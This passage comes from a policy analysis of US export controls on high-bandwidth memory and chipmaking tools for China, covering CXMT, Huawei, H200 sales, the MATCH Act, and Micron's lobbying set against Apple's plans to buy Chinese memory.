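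China's HBM production could grow quickly after 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China as a whole uses 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. In that scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

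### Chips without HBM

Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 avoid the HBM control. The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships as its own.

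Huawei sells the 950PR for reading prompts, where a chip can reuse each weight many times. By the roofline formula, the 950PR has to do about 625 operations at 8-bit precision for every byte it fetches to reach full speed, while the 950DT needs 250. When generating text for a single user, the 950PR would run at about 40% of the 950DT's speed. An operator can use one set of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, but the second set still needs fast memory.

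LPDDR is therefore a partial substitute. It lets Huawei save its HBM for the work that needs it most, so the control does less damage than a count of HBM stacks suggests. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips of this kind, though a continuing shortage could change those plans.

### American chips, bought or rented

Chinese companies can also get high-bandwidth memory inside finished American chips. Under the BIS rule of January 2026, Nvidia can apply to sell China up to half as many H200s as it has shipped for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this could allow sales of up to about one million chips. That many chips would contain about six million stacks of memory, three times SemiAnalysis's forecast of China's own production for the year.

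An H200 can perform about as many operations per second as an H100, so by Epoch AI's estimate, a million H200s would provide slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. IFP's earlier analysis, which used a lower estimate of Chinese production, put the ratio at about four to one.

The rule requires sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) distinguishes chips already in stock from new ones. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and demand for them had fallen sharply as customers moved to newer chips. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling this stock to China would leave American customers short of chips.

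Making new H200s would leave less memory for other chips, because the three HBM suppliers had already sold all their production for 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of the same type of HBM3E that Nvidia puts in its faster B200, which uses eight. Making 100,000 H200s for China could therefore delay 75,000 B200s. Since the B200 is much faster, the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

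IFP presents this as a maximum because it assumes suppliers cannot make more HBM. But Nvidia's behavior suggests the trade-off is real. The company had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly moved capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, while it waited for Chinese import approval. Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said H200 production would restart.

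H200 sales may take customers away from Huawei, as their supporters hope, but they also give China computing power that the HBM control was supposed to make scarce. The two policies fit together if the US government mainly wants to weaken Huawei, but not if it mainly wants to limit the total computing power available to Chinese AI developers.

Renting chips abroad also gets around the HBM control, because the memory never enters China. The US government restricted this only in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS will decide case by case. Data centers already serving such customers have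 until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license.

BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The limits on remote access do not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. This exemption may be hard to police, since a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. It is too early to tell how much rented computing power Chinese developers will lose.

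### Gaps in the equipment controls

China's future HBM production depends heavily on which machines CXMT can buy. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China older immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light. A factory can use these machines to print finer patterns than they were designed for by exposing a wafer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects.

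Zakaria (2025) argues in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that this could take CXMT as far as a slower version of HBM4. Micron used similar methods to make the DRAM for its own HBM4. Further progress would be difficult without the newer EUV machines, which China cannot buy, and without a better logic process for the base die. Making the base die on a memory process could also reduce CXMT's HBM4 bandwidth by about 10%.

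The controls also leave gaps in the tools for stacking. Epoch AI finds that US controls cover equipment for etching through-silicon vias from the American firm Lam Research, but not from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Export controls do not cover most machines for cutting, aligning and bonding dies. These include machines for hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder bumps, making taller stacks easier to fit into a package. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Some of the equipment it sold there may be for stacking logic dies, which Huawei also plans to do.

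Closing some gaps would do more than closing others. Zakaria notes that the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura already sell machines that can etch the vias, so a complete ban on foreign etching machines might achieve little. Restrictions on lithography, spare parts and hybrid bonding would probably matter more, but they would take time to work. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis concluding that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

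CXMT was not among the 140 companies BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which relied on China for 45% of its revenue. BIS reportedly considered adding CXMT in 2025, but the idea seems to have been dropped during trade talks.

In June 2026 the Pentagon put CXMT back on its separate list of Chinese military companies, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026). CXMT has sued to overturn the designation, according to Wang's *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (2026). The Pentagon's list does not stop toolmakers from supplying the company. CXMT still appeared to be off the Entity List in November, when Senator Tom Cotton called for its exclusion from the US market, according to Seyfferth's *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für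 Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (2026).

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

CXMT's decision to produce HBM3E at such low yields gives some support to critics of the controls. One of Reuters' sources said the company expects to charge more than foreign suppliers. A new manufacturer would normally struggle to sell a slower product at a higher price, but Chinese chip designers have few alternatives.

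The shortage could help Huawei's software in a similar way. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Chinese labs to find and help fix such problems as controls push more work onto Ascend. Zakaria adds that China might put more effort into other kinds of memory, such as high-bandwidth flash, though none is close to widespread use.

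However, more demand and effort may not speed up progress if Chinese companies cannot buy the best tools. Zakaria argues that China would catch up in HBM more quickly if the United States lifted its controls. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made competition harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so it may have started before the US government restricted China's HBM imports. The controls probably gave CXMT more eager customers for a project it would have pursued anyway.

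This reply is more convincing for controls on equipment than for controls on memory. Blocking HBM imports gives CXMT a protected market, while blocking equipment makes it harder for CXMT to serve that market. The US government has blocked HBM thoroughly but equipment only in part, which leaves Chinese memory makers with a strong reason to expand and many of the tools to do it.

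## What Micron and the rest of the industry want

Micron wants Congress to close some of the gaps in the equipment controls. Trivium China's *Micron backs US bill targeting China memory rivals* (2026) cites an April 2026 Reuters report that the company was a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict the chipmaking tools Micron's Chinese rivals can buy. Micron told lawmakers that China could come to dominate memory manufacturing unless Washington did more, according to the same Reuters report, cited in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026).

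### Micron's business in China

Micron lost business early in the chip dispute. In May 2023, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products after a security review. Many observers took this as retaliation for US export controls. Micron told investors that about half its revenue from customers headquartered in China was at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its total revenue.

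Its server business there did not recover. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China, though it would keep selling to Chinese carmakers and phone makers. Micron has less to lose in China than it once did, but still a lot. *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue* (Duprey, 2026) reports that management describes the company's exposure to China as fading. The revenue figure and management's description could both be right if China's share of sales is shrinking while sharply higher memory prices raise the total.

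Meanwhile, Micron has committed to expanding in the United States. In December 2024, the Commerce Department awarded it up to about $6.2 billion in subsidies for memory factories in Idaho and New York. In June 2025, Micron announced plans to spend about $200 billion on American factories and research, and to bring some HBM packaging to the country. Factories on that scale take many years to pay for themselves, and a large new competitor could push down memory prices before they do. Investors seem to worry about this too. Micron's shares fell 5% in October 2026 after CXMT announced plans to sell high-end server memory (Moadel, 2026, *Micron Falls 5% as China's CXMT Targets Server Memory; SanDisk Drops 4%*).

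### What the MATCH Act would do

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would first require US agencies to list, within 60 days, the machines that China cannot make in volume at a quality close to the market leader's. Some machines would be listed automatically, including all immersion lithography machines and all tools for etching and filling through-silicon vias, whatever their performance. The 2024 rule covers via-etching machines only above certain thresholds, so this part of the bill bears directly on HBM.

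The agencies would also list the factories that may not receive controlled tools. These would include any factory in China that makes advanced chips, and any factory that has ever belonged to SMIC, CXMT, the flash memory maker YMTC, Huawei or the chip manufacturer Hua Hong. Chinese toolmakers are covered too, as are companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies.

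The US government would then have 150 days to persuade allied countries to adopt matching controls on sales and servicing. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If an ally did not adopt the controls in time, the US government would have to impose them itself, either by claiming jurisdiction over the foreign machines or by restricting the American components inside them. The bill would cover a Dutch machine, for example, if it contained any controlled American content.

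ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the resulting controls as almost permanent, because no future president could remove them without Congress. But the bill would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Lawmakers soon softened the text. By April 20, a substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had replaced the outright denial of servicing with a license requirement, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill two days later. In June, Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defense bill that also gave allies more time:

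| Provision | Bill as introduced | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| License applications for tool sales | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Denied | License required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named |
| Through-silicon-via tools | Named, regardless of performance | Covered only if in listed control categories |

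CXMT would have found it hard to escape even the softer version. The amendment covers any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips, as defined in the existing export rules. Since December 2024, that definition has included DRAM that exceeds a certain density when stacked, and it would be hard to make HBM without exceeding it.

#### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not yet law on December 5, 2026, but it was close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. In July, Senate leaders prepared to add it along with two bills on finished AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and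 Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that leaders expected to release the defense package within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it and the president sign it. Faisal also reports that negotiators restored a 150-day deadline for allies but kept the softer rule on servicing, so ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China.

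#### How much the servicing rule could achieve

The deadline gives Chinese factories time to stockpile. In 2024, one month's notice was enough for Chinese companies to buy seven million HBM stacks, and the MATCH Act would give them at least five months. The original bill would require officials to explain what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they could extend the deadline. CXMT has probably stocked up already, so a ban on new sales would mostly affect its later expansion.

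Restrictions on servicing could take effect sooner, because they apply to machines that Chinese factories already own. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at the factories full time to calibrate tools and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. But many of these engineers are Chinese and live in China, so the factories could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. Lithography machines need new lasers as old ones wear out, and the main suppliers are the ASML subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, might fill some of the gap.

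China also has good domestic alternatives for etching and deposition, but not for lithography. The servicing rule would therefore matter mainly for ASML's machines, and its effect would depend on how often BIS approved licenses. A future administration could leave the law in place and still approve most license applications.

### Who gains and who loses

#### Samsung and SK hynix

The two Korean memory makers might gain more than Micron if CXMT slowed down, because they sell more memory, according to the Korean outlet Business Post, cited by TrendForce. But Business Post also reports that both companies make memory in China, and that badly drafted equipment rules could hurt those factories. Micron makes no memory wafers in China, so it can support strict controls with less concern about its own plants.

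The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories removes much of this risk for Samsung and SK hynix. But it would not cover an existing factory that they sold to a Chinese company. It also would not cover new factories, which discourages the Korean companies from expanding in China.

#### The toolmakers

The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have lobbied over the bill, and so has Japan's Tokyo Electron. TrendForce describes them as seeking relief, since export controls have already hurt their sales and China accounts for a large share of their revenue.

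American toolmakers have mixed interests. US rules stop them from servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. Servicing in China can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income, according to ChinaTalk. If the US government is going to restrict American toolmakers anyway, they are better off when it restricts their foreign competitors too. But they have reason to fear a longer list of banned tools and customers.

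Two clauses in Baumgartner's amendment would suit them. One forbids the Commerce Department from extending the deadline in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries. The other provides that nothing in the measure directs agencies to adopt controls that allies do not match.

Supporters of the bill also appeal to fairness. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) argues that American toolmakers face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese rivals do not, and that China has imported hundreds of immersion lithography machines from the Netherlands. The restrictions on servicing do differ, but the primer goes too far in presenting American companies as shut out of China. They still sell a lot there, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have their own export controls.

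#### The Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. According to ChinaTalk, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, argued in letters to parliament that countries should decide their own export controls. In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma then told Dutch lawmakers that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, according to Faisal.

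The Dutch parliament also made a strategic argument in a letter to American lawmakers, writing that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage they were meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). That could happen if ASML had less money for research, or if foreign toolmakers began redesigning their machines to avoid American parts. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has since announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

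Japan has a similar interest in protecting Tokyo Electron's business in China, for which it reportedly lobbied Washington in 2024.

ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. However, European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of particular companies. The US government has also been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years. Still, the Reagan case shows how hard it is to enforce such a rule if an allied government orders its companies to ignore it. The threat to act alone may be most useful for getting a compromise with the allies before the deadline.

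#### Beijing and the Chinese memory makers

In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trivium China's *Why China's chip industry fears the MATCH Act* (2026) reports that a policy employee at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published an article in June explaining why the industry saw the MATCH Act as a major threat. This is some evidence that the bill would do real damage, though Chinese companies would also have reason to oppose one that only raised their costs. CXMT is fighting its Pentagon designation in court.

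ChinaTalk suggests that China could retaliate with new limits on rare earth exports. Because Congress would have imposed the controls, American negotiators could tell Beijing that they had no power to remove them, which might make retaliation less useful. But China could also punish a company that had lobbied for the law, and it has already shown it is willing to ban Micron's products.

### Apple and the memory shortage

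Apple, one of the largest American buyers of memory, planned to buy chips from CXMT and YMTC. In the summer of 2026, Micron urged the Trump administration to reject the plan, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Chawake's *Micron fights to kill Apple's Chinese memory chip plan* (2026) reports that Micron warned the plan could devastate the American chip industry.

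Apple's reason was a severe shortage of memory. The industry used to go through periods of oversupply and collapsing prices, but the AI boom has made memory one of the main bottlenecks in building data centers. Duprey observes in *Apple Wants to Buy Blacklisted Chinese Memory* (2026) that the shortage has benefited Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

HBM makes the shortage worse for phone and laptop makers because it uses factory capacity that could produce ordinary DRAM. Going by the densities of two SK hynix dies, a gigabit of HBM3 takes about 1.85 times as much silicon as a gigabit of DDR4. If 30% of the HBM fails, each working gigabit takes about 2.6 times as much, before counting the smaller losses in ordinary memory. A supplier that switches a factory from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore removes far more ordinary DRAM from the market than it adds in HBM.

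Apple needed political support more than a change in the law. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Entity List do not generally stop a private American company from buying a listed firm's products. Apple might, however, need a license to send technical information to YMTC, because YMTC is on the Entity List.

Apple's purchases from CXMT would probably do little for Chinese AI in the next year or two but could help it more later. Until CXMT built more factories, every wafer it used for phone memory would leave one fewer for HBM. The extra revenue might not matter much, since Chinese memory makers are already having a record year. But meeting Apple's demanding standards could help CXMT improve its ordinary DRAM, which good HBM depends on. Large, steady orders would also make it safer for CXMT to build new factories.

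The risk to Micron follows a similar timetable. During a shortage it can easily sell its memory elsewhere, so losing some of Apple's orders would cost it little now. The loss would be more dangerous once supply caught up with demand, because CXMT would already have Apple, one of the world's largest memory buyers, as a customer.

### Micron's security case and its commercial interest

Critics can fairly say that Micron is asking the government to hold back a competitor. Micron's interest and the goal of limiting Chinese AI computing power overlap most on the tools for making HBM. If CXMT cannot buy good lithography and bonding machines, Huawei gets less HBM and Micron faces a weaker rival.

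Micron's commercial interests and the goal of limiting China's AI chips coincide less in ordinary memory. Keeping CXMT's DRAM out of phones protects Micron's sales but has only an indirect effect on AI chips. The link to AI chips is even weaker for YMTC's flash storage, which is not a substitute for HBM, although YMTC's subsidiary XMC has also worked on HBM. There may be other security reasons to avoid Chinese memory, such as dependence on a supplier that Beijing could cut off, but they need evidence other than a shortage of AI chips in China.

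Slowing CXMT would also probably keep memory prices higher for longer, because there would be fewer suppliers. Higher prices would help Micron pay for its new factories, but they would raise costs for American companies that buy memory and make computers, phones and data centers more expensive. Micron has no commercial reason to give those costs much weight.

In other cases, tighter controls conflict with Micron's interests. The 2024 rule took away potential customers for its HBM, although Micron loses little revenue from this while it can sell everything it makes. Micron also benefits from strong worldwide demand for AI chips, including those that Chinese companies buy or rent abroad. Duprey raised this issue with the November rule on remote access, because much of Micron's growth comes from data centers around the world. A memory maker would usually prefer to keep such customers, even when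 a government wants to restrict these sales to limit China's total computing power.

Micron's motive does not make its argument wrong. Nearly every company in this debate has money at stake: Apple wants more memory, ASML wants to keep its Chinese customers, and the American toolmakers want to sell as much as their competitors. A better test is whether people without Micron's interest reach the same conclusion. Some do on equipment, including Zakaria and Epoch AI. Micron's warning that Apple's purchases could devastate the American chip industry has much less independent support, and it is harder to believe while all three leading suppliers are benefiting from a shortage.

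Micron's reported argument to Congress is about Chinese dominance in memory, not AI safety or limits on the computing power that any country, including the United States, may use to train advanced models. A worldwide cap on HBM would restrict Micron's own sales, so its support for the MATCH Act does not indicate that it would accept one.
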